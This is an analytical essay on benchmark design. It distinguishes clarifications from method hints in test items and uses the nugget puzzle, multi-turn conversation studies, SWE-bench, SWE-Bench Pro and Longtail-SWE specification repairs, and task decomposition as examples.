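| (a) "Which number of nuggets can't you buy?" | 22 | 4.5 bits |
| (a) with "above 30" added | 4 (31, 34, 37 and 43) | 2 bits |
| (b) asks for the largest | 1 | 0 bits |
| (c) adds the hint to (b) | 1 | 0 bits |
| (d) lists the steps | 1 | 0 bits |

Adding "above 30" to (a) partially clarifies the task, removing about 2.5 bits of uncertainty. The hint in (c) removes no more uncertainty than (b), because (b) already removes all of it.

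The effect of a rewrite depends on the wording it starts from. An evaluator who goes straight from (a) to (d) also removes 4.5 bits, since the steps in (d) lead only to a total of 43. That rewrite both clarifies the item and gives away the method. Evaluators can separate the two effects by asking whether the ideal solver would need each sentence of the rewrite. If the item opens with the question in (b), the ideal solver wouldn't need any of the steps in (d).

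The neuroscientist David Marr made a related distinction in his book *Vision* (1982) between what a system computes and how it computes it. One of his examples was a cash register. It computes addition, which can be defined without mentioning digits. To do so, it might work through decimal digits from right to left with carrying, or it might use some other notation and procedure. Wording (b) specifies what to compute, while the hint in (c) and the steps in (d) concern how to compute it. The mended version of (d) passes the mapping criterion because a mapping describes only what a system computes, and different procedures can produce the same mapping.

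### What a hint is worth to a real system

How much the hint in (c) helps a real system depends on the system. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information so that its amount depends on who receives it. They start with an encrypted message intercepted from an enemy. In Shannon's classical theory, the message contains a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader can learn almost nothing from it.

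Their definition needs three ingredients. *Y* is the thing to predict, *X* is what the observer sees, and *V* is the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Each rule gives a probability to every possible value of *Y*, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the value that turned out to be true. *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in *V* can achieve after seeing *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) is the lowest without seeing anything. The *usable information* that *X* gives about *Y* is the difference:

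*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

If *V* contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's measure, which corresponds to the ideal solver. A real system has a smaller *V*.

A hint arrives on top of an item, so its value is whatever it adds for an observer who already has the item. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure that fits this case. Suppose a system answers 43 in a quarter of its runs with wording (b) and in three quarters with (c). Its penalty on the correct answer falls from 2 bits to about 0.4, so the hint is worth about 1.6 bits to this system. (The calculation is rough, since the definition averages over many cases and uses the best rule available, where this uses one system's replies to one puzzle.)

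Shannon's theory also explains why a method hint doesn't help an ideal solver. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, nothing computed from *X* can contain more information about *Y* than *X* does. The hint in (c) follows from the box sizes by arithmetic, so an ideal solver could have produced it unaided. But arithmetic on wording (a) can't show that the asker meant the largest total. Xu and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't hold for usable information, because decrypting a message creates usable information for an ordinary reader. Scaffolding also creates usable information for an ordinary solver.

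Xu and colleagues require that the observer always be able to ignore *X*, so that seeing more never hurts on average. Language models, however, can't reliably ignore what they are given, so even a good clarification can lower a score. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, which is negative when a model would have done better without the input.

### Conventions and obvious meanings

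Whether two wordings set the same task depends on what the ideal solver knows. Take the item "What is log 1000?" A chemist will probably answer 3, using base ten. A mathematician may answer 6.9 and a computer scientist 10, because their fields use other bases. Unlimited computing power doesn't reveal which base is meant, because a convention is a fact about how people write and can't be derived. For a solver that gives the three readings equal odds, adding "base 10" removes about 1.6 bits of uncertainty. In a chemistry exam, the ideal solver already knows the convention, so adding "base 10" helps only candidates who don't.

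If the ideal solver is assumed to know too little, a rewrite that gives away the answer can count as clarification. For example, an item might ask which of two compounds boils at the lower temperature, and a rewrite might add both boiling points. An ideal solver that doesn't know them learns something from the addition, so it counts as clarification. The ideal solver should therefore know everything the test measures as well as everything the test takes for granted. Any sentence that still gives it new information can't be giving away the knowledge under test.

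Evaluators should decide what the ideal solver knows before they see any results. Otherwise, they could remove knowledge from the ideal solver until a hint they favour counts as clarification. This is harder to do in mathematics, because an ideal solver can derive any theorem the evaluator leaves out. The criterion is less secure in factual subjects, where a fact such as a boiling point has to be on the list of what the solver knows.

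A different difficulty arises when a wording has several possible readings but one is clearly meant. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a problem from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increases the value of the house by 150%. How much profit did he make? The intended answer is $70,000, because the value rises by 150% of the purchase price, to $200,000, and Josh has spent $130,000. But a reader could apply the 150% to the whole $130,000, which makes the house worth $325,000 and the profit $195,000.

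The clearer an item already is, the more an attempt to clarify it resembles a hint. If an ideal solver that knows how people write school problems gives the intended reading a probability of 90 per cent, its uncertainty is only about 0.5 bits, so adding "of its purchase price" can't remove more than that. The added words also show a weaker solver which number to multiply, and turning prose into sums is much of what a word problem tests. If the two readings were equally likely, the same words would remove a full bit.

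Evaluators can estimate these odds by giving the item to a group of people with the expected background and counting their answers. The estimate for (a) would probably be well below 4.5 bits, the maximum for 22 possibilities, because someone used to such puzzles would guess that the asker wants the largest total. If 90 per cent of the group guess this and the rest split evenly among the other 21 totals, the uncertainty is about 0.9 bits.

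### The same facts in one message or several

Users often give an assistant their requirements over several messages. After the last one, an ideal solver knows as much as it would have learned from a single complete message, so by the criterion the conversation and the single message set the same task. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses much the same definition of equivalence, under which a single prompt matches a conversation if its task-relevant information is the union of the information in the user's messages.

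Laban and colleagues tested whether models do equally well when a task arrives in one message and when it is spread over a conversation. They took between 90 and 120 instructions for each of six kinds of task, including code, database queries and school mathematics, and cut each instruction into *shards*, short statements that carry one piece of information each. In one problem, the first shard asks for Josh's profit on a house, and later ones give the price, the cost of repairs and the increase in value. Fifteen models received each task in three forms: the original instruction, all the shards as a bulleted list in one message, and a conversation in which another model played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. Each model attempted every task ten times in each form, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

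With the bulleted list, the models scored on average 95.1 per cent of what they scored on the original instruction. In conversation their scores fell by an average of 39 per cent, even though the scoring favoured conversation by counting the best of several attempts. Laban and colleagues included the list to show that cutting up the instruction didn't lose information. It shows this only for the instructions they kept, because they had already discarded any whose list version scored below 80 per cent of the original in trial runs. That selection can't explain the 39 per cent drop.

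Most of the drop came from inconsistency. A model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores on an item) were only 16 per cent worse in conversation, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same item more than doubled. Models also tended to answer before they had all the facts. On the code and mathematics tasks, they averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Scores improved by about 1 per cent when the models were warned that requirements might arrive gradually. Even when the user's last message restated every shard, and so contained the whole specification, the models did worse than with a single prompt.

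These were models from 2025 and earlier. Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the small open model Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Their figures don't compare directly with Laban's percentages because they graded only the final answer and report points. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested systems that look up documents before answering, found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-message performance. Some of the other systems lost accuracy as soon as the question became a set of clues, before the clues were spread over several turns.

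Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that users leave out part of what they mean, so even a larger model couldn't recover the missing information from the conversation. If that were right, the ideal solver would be uncertain too, and the conversation would set a vaguer task than the single prompt. Their experiment used four of Laban's six kinds of task, with the shards in a logical order. GPT-5.2 scored an average of 91 on the full instructions (the paper prints 92.7, but its four task scores average 91) and 48.5 in conversation. When a second model, the mediator, rewrote each conversation as one complete request, the score rose to 72.6.

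That recovery counts against their explanation. By the data processing inequality, a rewrite can't contain more information than its source. The mediator also had a short list of rules distilled from a few earlier examples, such as to rely on the user's facts and ignore the assistant's speculation. These rules carry some information about how the simulated users talk, but none about Josh's house. The facts behind the 24 recovered points were already in the conversation, and GPT-5.2 hadn't used them properly.

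Li and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier replies caused its failures. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and let the model answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. The average gain over all tasks was 2.7 points, and coding got worse. So a model's earlier replies can improve or worsen the outcome even when the user's specification stays the same.

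Chen and colleagues tried to remove the loss by training five small models to wait until they had the facts, and then to answer in conversation as they had answered the bulleted list. On school mathematics this closed 75 to 100 per cent of the gap. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent in conversation, against 71.5 on the list before training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap reflects the models' behaviour rather than their capability. That seems right for the arithmetic, because each model learned from its own answers, but before training the models did lack the habit of waiting for missing facts. Models also have difficulties beyond tracking what the user wants. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a correct statement of the user's final wishes after a shifting dialogue, and the models improved but still did worse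 than with a single request.

### Help with reading

The conversations show that the ideal-solver criterion doesn't account for the effort of reading. Gathering scattered facts into one message tells an ideal solver nothing new, so the criterion puts it in the same class as the hint in (c). Breaking up a tangled sentence falls in that class too, although most evaluators would call it clarification.

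Another way to separate most of these cases is to ask whether someone who can't solve the item could have written the addition. A clerk who knows no number theory could put Josh's figures in a list, or could ask whoever wrote wording (a) what "which number" meant and write "largest". Nobody could write the hint in (c) without knowing that six totals in a row are enough. Liu's mediator did work a clerk could do, since it rewrote requests without solving them. The question doesn't settle every case, because a clerk might turn a word problem into an equation without being able to solve it, and that rewording does part of the calculation for the solver.

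An evaluator can sort most additions with these two questions. If an ideal solver would need the added sentence, the original wording left something open, and earlier failures may have been misunderstandings. If only an ordinary solver would need it, and a clerk could have written it, the sentence helps with reading, and whether to keep it depends on whether the test measures how well systems handle messy requests. Any other addition helps with the method. Only trials with real systems can show how much it helps, because a useless tip and a complete recipe both give an ideal solver zero bits of information. The criterion also doesn't suit a test such as ARC-AGI-3, where finding a game's goal is part of the task, because it would count an explanation of the goal as clarification.

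## Stating what a solution must do without saying how

As a working rule, makers of software benchmarks describe how the finished program should behave but not how to write it. They need this rule because the original requests for software changes often omit details that the grader checks, and someone has to add them.

### From an old code change to a test item

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for building test items from past code fixes. Its items come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users report bugs or request features in *issues* and developers propose edits to the code in *pull requests*. Once a pull request has fixed an issue, a benchmark maker can give a model the issue and the code from before the fix, and ask it to do the work again. The developer's edits become the *reference solution*, which many papers call the gold patch.

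The grading also comes from the pull request. The benchmark maker chooses a pull request in which the developer added or changed automatic tests, and runs the tests before and after applying the reference solution. Tests that fail before and pass after show whether a model's solution fixes the issue, and those that pass both times show whether it broke anything else. The model doesn't see these *hidden tests*, and it solves the item only if its solution passes them all.

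Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that solving an issue usually takes a long exchange between users and developers, often with screenshots and links. The tests reflect what the developer decided by the end of that exchange, but the issue text wasn't written as a test question and may contain only the opening complaint.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task based on a request from a user of pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. The user wanted the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, but the user's request never mentions it. A model can therefore produce the diagrams the user wanted and still fail,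 because the test file won't load without that function.

In another case, a developer fixed three faults in one mathematical function with a single pull request. The benchmark took its task description from an issue about only one of the faults, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed on the others.

Even an ideal solver would fail the pyreverse item, because it could not deduce the name a developer chose for a helper function. Adding the name to the instructions therefore clarifies the task.

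Faults like these survived careful screening. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 items that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI later had at least six engineers review each of the 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests enforced implementation details that the description left open, and in 18.8 per cent they checked functions that it didn't mention. The review covered only items that a model had trouble with, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But even if the other 362 items had no serious faults, about 16 per cent of the set would be faulty.

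An underspecified item can also test memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled that the project had added such a parameter at about that time. Of two equally skilled models, the one that had seen the project's later history would pass.

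### What counts as behaviour

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, a system for auditing coding benchmarks, compare three sets of behaviour. *B*(*T*) is what the tests check. *B*(*P*) is what the prompt requires, including whatever follows from it together with the project's documented behaviour. *B*(*G*) is everything that the reference solution does. In a well-made item, each set lies inside the next:

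*B*(*T*) ⊆ *B*(*P*) ⊆ *B*(*G*)

The reference solution does more than the prompt requires because its developer had to make choices the prompt leaves open. In the pyreverse item, the tests use one of those choices, the name `get_annotation`, which isn't in the prompt, so the first inclusion fails.

An evaluator can repair such an item by changing the tests or by adding to the prompt. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), a benchmark of 202 items in 13 less common programming languages, describes a repair to the tests. One item required a program to accept descriptions in a newer text format as well as the old one. Three solutions by Claude Opus 5.5 did this but failed because the tests also required the program to convert old-format text into the new format, which nobody had requested. The repaired tests check only that the old format still works, and the same three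 solutions pass. The prompt didn't have to change, so the repair could not reveal how to solve the item.

Adding to the prompt is less work because the original tests can stay as they are. Deng and colleagues write that their added requirements state the expected behaviour without prescribing how to implement it, a rule meant to keep the additions harmless. The three sets suggest a stricter rule of adding only what the tests check and the prompt lacks. Any other detail from the reference solution isn't needed to stop the tests from rejecting valid work, and it may help the solver with the method.

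What counts as behaviour, however, depends on who is observing the program. For someone using pyreverse, its behaviour is the diagram it draws. For a program that loads `get_annotation`, such as a hidden test, the function's name is part of the behaviour too. If a test checks that one function calls another, that piece of internal design also counts as behaviour, and the rule permits an evaluator to write it into the prompt.

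A clarification can also define behaviour by describing a procedure. Yao and colleagues discuss an item in which a program receives entries such as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`, where the part after the colon is the file to write to. The prompt doesn't specify how to handle a file name that itself contains a colon. The reference solution handles this case, but many models' solutions don't. Yao and colleagues suggest adding an instruction to split each entry "at its first colon only". This removes the ambiguity but also gives the solver a step of the algorithm. An evaluator could instead state that file names may contain colons, leaving the solver to work out where to split.

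### The written requirements in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, built by Scale AI, has 1,865 items from 41 projects, and 731 of the items are public. Its makers started from pairs of consecutive versions of a project, so they often had little text to work with. One change came with only the note "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". The item's writers expanded this into a full report, explaining that the program can't read address books in the newer format, listing the steps to reproduce the problem, and adding that the importer should skip unknown fields without stopping.

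This rewritten report is the *problem statement*. Every item also has a list of *requirements*, written by people who consulted the reference solution and the tests. If a solution must create or change functions that other code will use, the item also has an *interface* giving their names, inputs, outputs and file locations. Deng and colleagues write that an agent should be able to solve the task from the problem statement alone, and that the requirements and interface remove ambiguity.

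They tested what the additions contribute by removing them. With all three texts, GPT-5 solved 25.9 per cent of the public items (about 189) and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7 per cent. With the problem statement alone, GPT-5 solved 8.4 per cent (about 61) and Opus 4.1 solved 8.2 per cent.

Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to the tests. Without the requirements and interface, a model may solve the problem in a valid way that the tests weren't written to accept. The pyreverse item shows that this happens. But the fall would look the same if the additions had told the models how to solve the items, and the one example that Deng and colleagues print in full gives some reason to think the additions did.

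The example comes from Open Library, which aims to make a web page for every published book. Its BookWorm service collects information about books from Amazon and another database, ISBNdb. The problem statement says that BookWorm should try Google Books when the Amazon lookup fails or when only a 13-digit book number is available. It lists the fields to read and says that the service should return nothing if Google Books finds no match or more than one. Eight requirements follow, and the table sorts six details from them by whether they would be new to an ideal solver that had read the project's code.

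| Detail in the requirements | New to an ideal solver? | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Use Google Books only if the request sets both `high_priority` and `stage_import` | Yes | Behaviour |
| Log a warning if Google Books returns several matches | Yes | Behaviour |
| Name the new function `stage_from_google_books` | Yes | A name that tests may load |
| Add `google_books` to the list `STAGED_SOURCES` in `openlibrary/core/imports.py` | Probably not | Where to edit |
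| Save the data with `Batch.add_items` | Probably not | How to do it |
| In `scripts/promise_batch_imports.py`, replace the Amazon-only logic with a call to `stage_bookworm_metadata` | Probably not | Where to edit and how |

The first three rows fit the rule about behaviour, if a name that tests load counts as behaviour. The last three describe parts of the reference solution. (A test might check one of them directly, for example by confirming that the list contains the new entry. The model would then need the detail to pass, but only because the test enforces a design choice.)

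Six of the eight requirements name a source file. The interface puts every new function in one file and divides the lookup into fetching, processing and storing. Deng and colleagues nevertheless write that requirements never include specific code and don't leak solutions. They are right about the code, because the solver still has to write all of it. But the solver no longer has to work out which files to change, which is part of the work when the average reference solution changes 4.1 files.

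Deng and colleagues could answer that they never meant to test this. They say the benchmark measures how well a model implements a change after receiving significant detail, and that the version without requirements might be interesting in its own right, since real requests are often vague. That is a good reason to remove ambiguity, but not to remove the search for the right files, because a request can be clear about what a program should do without saying which files do it now.

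The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it removed the requirements and the interface together and recorded only whether each solution passed. A valid solution with an unexpected function name fails in the same way as one that leaves a file unchanged. Restoring the interface would recover most of the loss if missing names caused it, while restoring the requirements would matter more if the main cause was missing advice.

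The most direct check would be for engineers to judge GPT-5's failed solutions against the problem statement, without consulting the reference solution. GPT-5 solved about 128 fewer items with the problem statement alone. If the engineers found 100 valid solutions among those extra failures, Deng and colleagues' explanation would account for most of the fall. If they found 20, most of the fall would reflect help that the model had lost. The TESTJACK system already has a reviewer that judges solutions against the prompt alone, but Yao and colleagues use it to audit solutions that passed.

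An easier check would add a third version of the prompt, containing the problem statement and only the names and exact messages that the tests use. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) already generate something close to this for their own items, extracting an interface from the reference solution but keeping only the functions and classes that the tests exercise. The SWE-Bench Pro interface lists every public function and class that the solution created or changed. A score near 25.9 per cent on the third version would mean that GPT-5 had mostly lacked names. It would still be imperfect evidence, since a name like `stage_from_google_books` gives away a little of the design.

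Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 classify failures from the runs with full instructions. Of the faulty solutions that Opus 4.1 submitted, 4.9 per cent changed the wrong file. The rate may be low because the model finds its way around code easily, or because the instructions named the files. A count from the runs without the requirements would help to show which, but Deng and colleagues don't report one.

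Some evidence from Longtail-SWE supports their explanation. Its makers repaired the tests for 63 items and left the descriptions unchanged. Dobrovolskii and colleagues graded the same Opus 5.5 solutions with both sets of tests, and the pass rate rose from 29.1 per cent with the old tests to 67.2 per cent with the new ones. The whole increase came from the grading, even though some of the new tests were stricter. The repairers had studied models' attempts at these items before revising the tests, which may have favoured the kinds of solution that models tend to write. Still, the result shows that tests taken from old pull requests can reject a great deal of valid work. We can't infer from it how much of SWE-Bench Pro's fall has the same cause, because those items went through a different review.

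### Requests that already contain the fix

The original request can give away part of the solution before evaluators add anything to it, because people who report bugs often suggest how to fix them. In *AGENTLESS*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) classified by hand the 300 items of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The issue contained the exact reference solution in 4.3 per cent of items and described all the steps needed to reach it in another 9.7 per cent. In 5.0 per cent it proposed a fix that differed from the one the developers adopted, and in 10.0 per cent it lacked information that a solver needed.

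The systems that Xia and colleagues compared did better on issues that described the steps, and best on issues that said in words which part of the code to change. These systems date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, which may depend less on such hints. When the researchers removed the items that contained the exact solution, a misleading one or too little information, the ranking of the systems barely changed, and their own system's score rose from 32.0 to 33.7 per cent.

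A task's original wording therefore deserves the same scrutiny as added wording. In Longtail-SWE, a model looks for implementation hints in each issue and replaces them with the marker [HIDDEN]. The final set has 113 such replacements across 56 of its 202 items.

Dobrovolskii and colleagues print two examples, and neither is straightforward. One is a complaint about LiveKit, a library that programmers build into Android apps. The library switches on a logging tool for the whole app, which takes control of logging away from the app's developers. The complaint ended by suggesting, in a passage now hidden, that the library could stop switching the tool on, pass its messages to the app to handle, or provide a setting to turn the logging off. These suggestions look like implementation hints, but they also describe behaviour, because an app developer would notice which one the library adopted.

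Hiding the list of three remedies takes away an ordinary solver's starting points. It may also make it harder for an ideal solver to tell which results the grader will accept, since the options are no longer limited to three. But if the tests accept only one of the three, a solver that chose either of the others would have failed for following the user's advice. If the tests accept any reasonable remedy, hiding the list does not harm the specification.

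The other example concerns RabbitMQ, a system that passes messages between programs. The issue is a request to replace the lock used to manage temporary credentials with a `gen_server`, a standard Erlang component for a process that holds data and answers requests. All of that is still visible. The hidden sentence added that the new component could skip startup when the credentials are permanent.

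Here the visible part names the design and the hidden part describes what the program might do in a particular situation. A strict reading of the rule would have hidden the first and kept the second, which would have ruined the item. The user asked for a new design because the old one was too complicated, so a solver that kept the lock and improved it would not have done what the user wanted. When a request is about how the code is written, the "how" is the task, and an evaluator can't use the rule about behaviour to decide what to hide.

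### How 68 words became 401

After the hints are masked, the models that repair Longtail-SWE's items can add clarifications to a description but can't change its existing text. The clarifications must state expected behaviour without revealing the reference solution. One model attempts the item, a second judges whether the item or the attempt was at fault, and a third makes repairs. This cycle repeats until three judge models accept the item.

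Dobrovolskii and colleagues show what this did to an item from FlexiChains, a package for the programming language Julia. The package stores statistical results in summaries, and a user wanted to merge two of them, for example one containing averages and one containing intervals. The original description had 68 words. The repaired one has 401, including the original text unchanged. The tests did not change, so they already graded everything the new text covers.

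The additions say what should happen in cases that the user didn't discuss:

- If both summaries contain the same statistic, the value from the later one wins.
- If a combination of variable and statistic is in neither summary, the result contains a "missing" marker there.
- If the two summaries label their variables with different types of key, the program gives a warning that includes the words "different key types".
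- If the summaries cover different stretches of data, merging stops with an error called `DimensionMismatch`.
- If there are three or more summaries, the program combines them as if merging two at a time.

All of these additions describe behaviour, and none specifies which file to open or which function to call. The repair therefore satisfies the rule as written. The line with the words "different key types" is clearly clarification, because no solver could guess them. The line about the later value is different, because Julia already merges dictionaries that way, and an ideal solver that knows Julia would probably have done the same unprompted.

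The line about missing values is the hardest to classify as clarification or scaffolding. A careful programmer merging two tables will eventually notice that some cells have no value and will have to choose what to put there. The description now specifies the choice that the tests require. It also reveals that the problem exists, and noticing such cases is a large part of what distinguishes good programmers from poor ones. An evaluator can't easily specify the choice without revealing the problem. The alternative is to change the tests to accept any sensible treatment of an empty cell.

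A description that covers every case can therefore make an item easier without revealing anything about the method. Dobrovolskii and colleagues defend the longer text by arguing that a solver couldn't reliably infer these details. But a solver who couldn't infer the whole list may still be able to infer several of its entries.

Nobody knows how much the 333 extra words helped. The comparison of old and new tests covered only the 63 items whose descriptions had stayed the same, and Dobrovolskii and colleagues say they did not evaluate the description changes separately. They also acknowledge their revisions may have changed what some tasks ask for. For the remaining 139 items, a reader can't tell how much of a model's score comes from a fairer specification and how much from a list of cases to remember. Running each model on the old and new descriptions with the repaired tests would measure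 the combined effect of the clarifications, and adding them a few at a time would show which ones mattered.

### How far reviewers agree

The code that comes with an item can settle a question that the description leaves open. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public items, OpenAI gave AI agents access to each suspect item's code so that they could distinguish ordinary ambiguity from true underspecification. A solver can often resolve ordinary ambiguity by studying nearby code and the project's conventions, but it can't resolve true underspecification that way.

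In the Open Library item, a solver can work out how to store a record from Google Books by looking at how the program stores records from Amazon. But the rule that the fallback needs both `high_priority` and `stage_import` may not appear anywhere in the old code, and in that case a solver could only guess it. Explaining in the prompt how to store the record saves the solver some reading, whereas stating the fallback rule supplies information that the item lacked.

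The distinction depends on how far a solver can reasonably be expected to look, and on whether the code points clearly to one answer. If half of a project's functions begin with `fetch_` and half with `get_`, its conventions don't determine the name of a new function. Reviewers have to judge such cases, so how well they agree matters.

OpenAI compared two kinds of review on 286 suspect items. In one, agents investigated the items and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each item. The engineers classed 249 items as broken, compared with 200 in the agent-assisted review. Where the agent-assisted review assigned a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it in 74 per cent of cases. The types included tests that are too strict, tests that check too little, and prompts that are underspecified or misleading. An engineer could choose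 several types for one item, which makes overlap more likely.

Agreement was much lower in Longtail-SWE. Two engineers independently judged whether 65 tasks were defective, and wrote down a reason for every decision. One marked 44 as defective and the other 41. They gave the same verdict on 40 tasks, or 62 per cent. But two people who marked that many tasks at random would agree on about 55 per cent, because both would call most of them defective. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

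κ = (0.62 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.15

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The engineers discussed the 25 tasks they had disagreed on and decided that 21 were defective, usually because one of them had spotted a fault the other had missed. So they seem to have differed mainly in what they noticed and less in their standards, though a discussion favors whoever can point to a specific fault. The 65 tasks came from several stages of construction, so these numbers don't show what share of the finished benchmark's tasks are defective.

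Dobrovolskii and colleagues checked their three judge models against the engineers' final verdicts. The judges caught 49 of the 51 defective tasks but also rejected 7 of the 14 sound ones. The authors treat these false alarms as a waste of computing, but the false alarms could also lead to unneeded clarifications in task descriptions. A sound task that the judges reject goes to a repairer that can add to the original description but can't shorten it.

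Models do worse when they judge clarity from an issue. Badertdinov and colleagues compared models' verdicts with the human ratings behind SWE-bench Verified, in which an issue counts as underspecified if any one of three annotators says so. With the prompt they adopted, the model was right in 83 per cent of the cases it flagged but found only 10 per cent of the cases it was looking for. The paper doesn't say which class this was, but the overall accuracy of 65 per cent fits underspecified issues. If so, the model missed nine in ten issues that at least one annotator had found unclear.

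These reviewers all looked for faults that make an item unfair, such as missing information or bad tests. Badertdinov and colleagues are among the few to have measured a separate problem, how often descriptions give away too much. They had one model write descriptions of 509 items based on the developers' pull requests, which often explain the solution, and had another compare each description with SWE-Bench Pro's text for the same item. The second model found implementation details beyond that text in 23.0 per cent of the descriptions and an explicit solution in 2.4 per cent.

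The judge compared generated descriptions with SWE-Bench Pro's own problem statement, requirements and interface, and looked only for details that went beyond them. A description that told the solver to edit `openlibrary/core/imports.py` would have counted as clean, because the requirements also name that file.

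## Dividing a task into steps

Listing the steps of a method, as wording (d) of the nugget puzzle does, is the most thorough way to give the method away. Evaluators sometimes do this by accident while trying to be clear. Benchmark makers also do it on purpose, because a score of zero on a long problem doesn't show how far the model got. In both cases, the divided item tests less than the original.

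### What a list of steps removes

Suppose a manager asks a system which of the company's regions earned the most last month. The sales records have prices in several currencies, and returned goods are in a separate file. To get the right answer, the system must subtract the returns, convert the prices to one currency and add them up by region, though the manager mentions none of this.

A system given only the request has to work out this plan itself by detecting the second file and the mixed currencies. It then has to use earlier results in later steps, so that the regional totals are based on the corrected figures. If an early step goes wrong, it has to recover, perhaps by detecting that one region's total is a hundred times larger than the rest. An evaluator who divides the task can do any of this work for the system.

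Say the system finds the plan with probability 0.6 and performs each of the three steps correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Its answer is wrong if it lacks the plan or gets any step wrong.

| What the system receives | Chance of success | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.31 | Finding a method and carrying it out |
| The request and the list of steps | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51 | Carrying out a known method from start to finish |
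| One step, with correct results from the steps before it | 0.8 | Performing a single step |

All three figures correctly describe the same system, but an evaluator who reports a 0.8 success rate at "sales analysis" makes a very different claim from one who reports 0.31.

Another system might find the plan 95 per cent of the time but perform each step correctly only 69 per cent of the time. It also succeeds on about 31 per cent of unaided attempts. Giving it the plan raises this only to 33 per cent, because it usually finds the plan anyway. The two systems therefore score about the same unaided, but the second looks much worse when both are given the steps.

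None of these figures accounts for recovery from errors. Suppose the first system checks its final answers, notices half of the wrong ones and redoes all three steps in those cases. With the plan supplied, its success rate rises from 0.51 to about 0.64. Its score on single steps stays at 0.8, because the evaluator has already replaced any wrong earlier result with a correct one.

### Setting the earlier answers right or wrong

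Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, turn this reasoning into a formal method for multimodal models, which take in images and video as well as text. They divide each task into *unit tasks* and draw a diagram of which ones depend on which. The unit tasks that another depends on directly are its *prerequisites*. A model's capability on a unit task *X* is then

Cap(*X*; *a*) = *P*(*X* = 1 | do(prerequisites of *X* = *a*))

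This is the probability that the model gets *X* right when the evaluator puts all of its prerequisites into the state *a*. The word "do" marks the fact that the evaluator sets the state and doesn't merely observe it. There are three states, and so three quantities:

- *Natural capability* is the model's success when the evaluator leaves the prerequisites alone and the model has to manage them itself.
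- *Intrinsic capability* is its success when the prompt contains the correct answers to the prerequisites.
- *Resilience capability* is its success when the prompt contains wrong answers to them.

For the last step of the sales item, natural capability is 0.31 and intrinsic capability is 0.8. Resilience capability is the chance of naming the right region after receiving wrong figures, which the single-step score does not measure.

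The Google researchers built a benchmark called CADET to measure these quantities. It has 10 tasks divided into 46 unit tasks, with more than 33,000 questions written by people, and each question has both a correct answer and a wrong one drawn at random from the possible answers. They ran 12 models on it. The average scores on unit tasks that have prerequisites were as follows:

| Type of unit task | Natural | Intrinsic | Share of errors that correct prerequisites remove |
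|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | about 51% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

The cognitive tasks have the lowest scores in the first column, but they move from last place to second when the models are given correct prerequisites. More than half of the failures on these tasks therefore began before the reasoning step, for example in misjudging what a picture shows. Most of the spatial and temporal failures remain.

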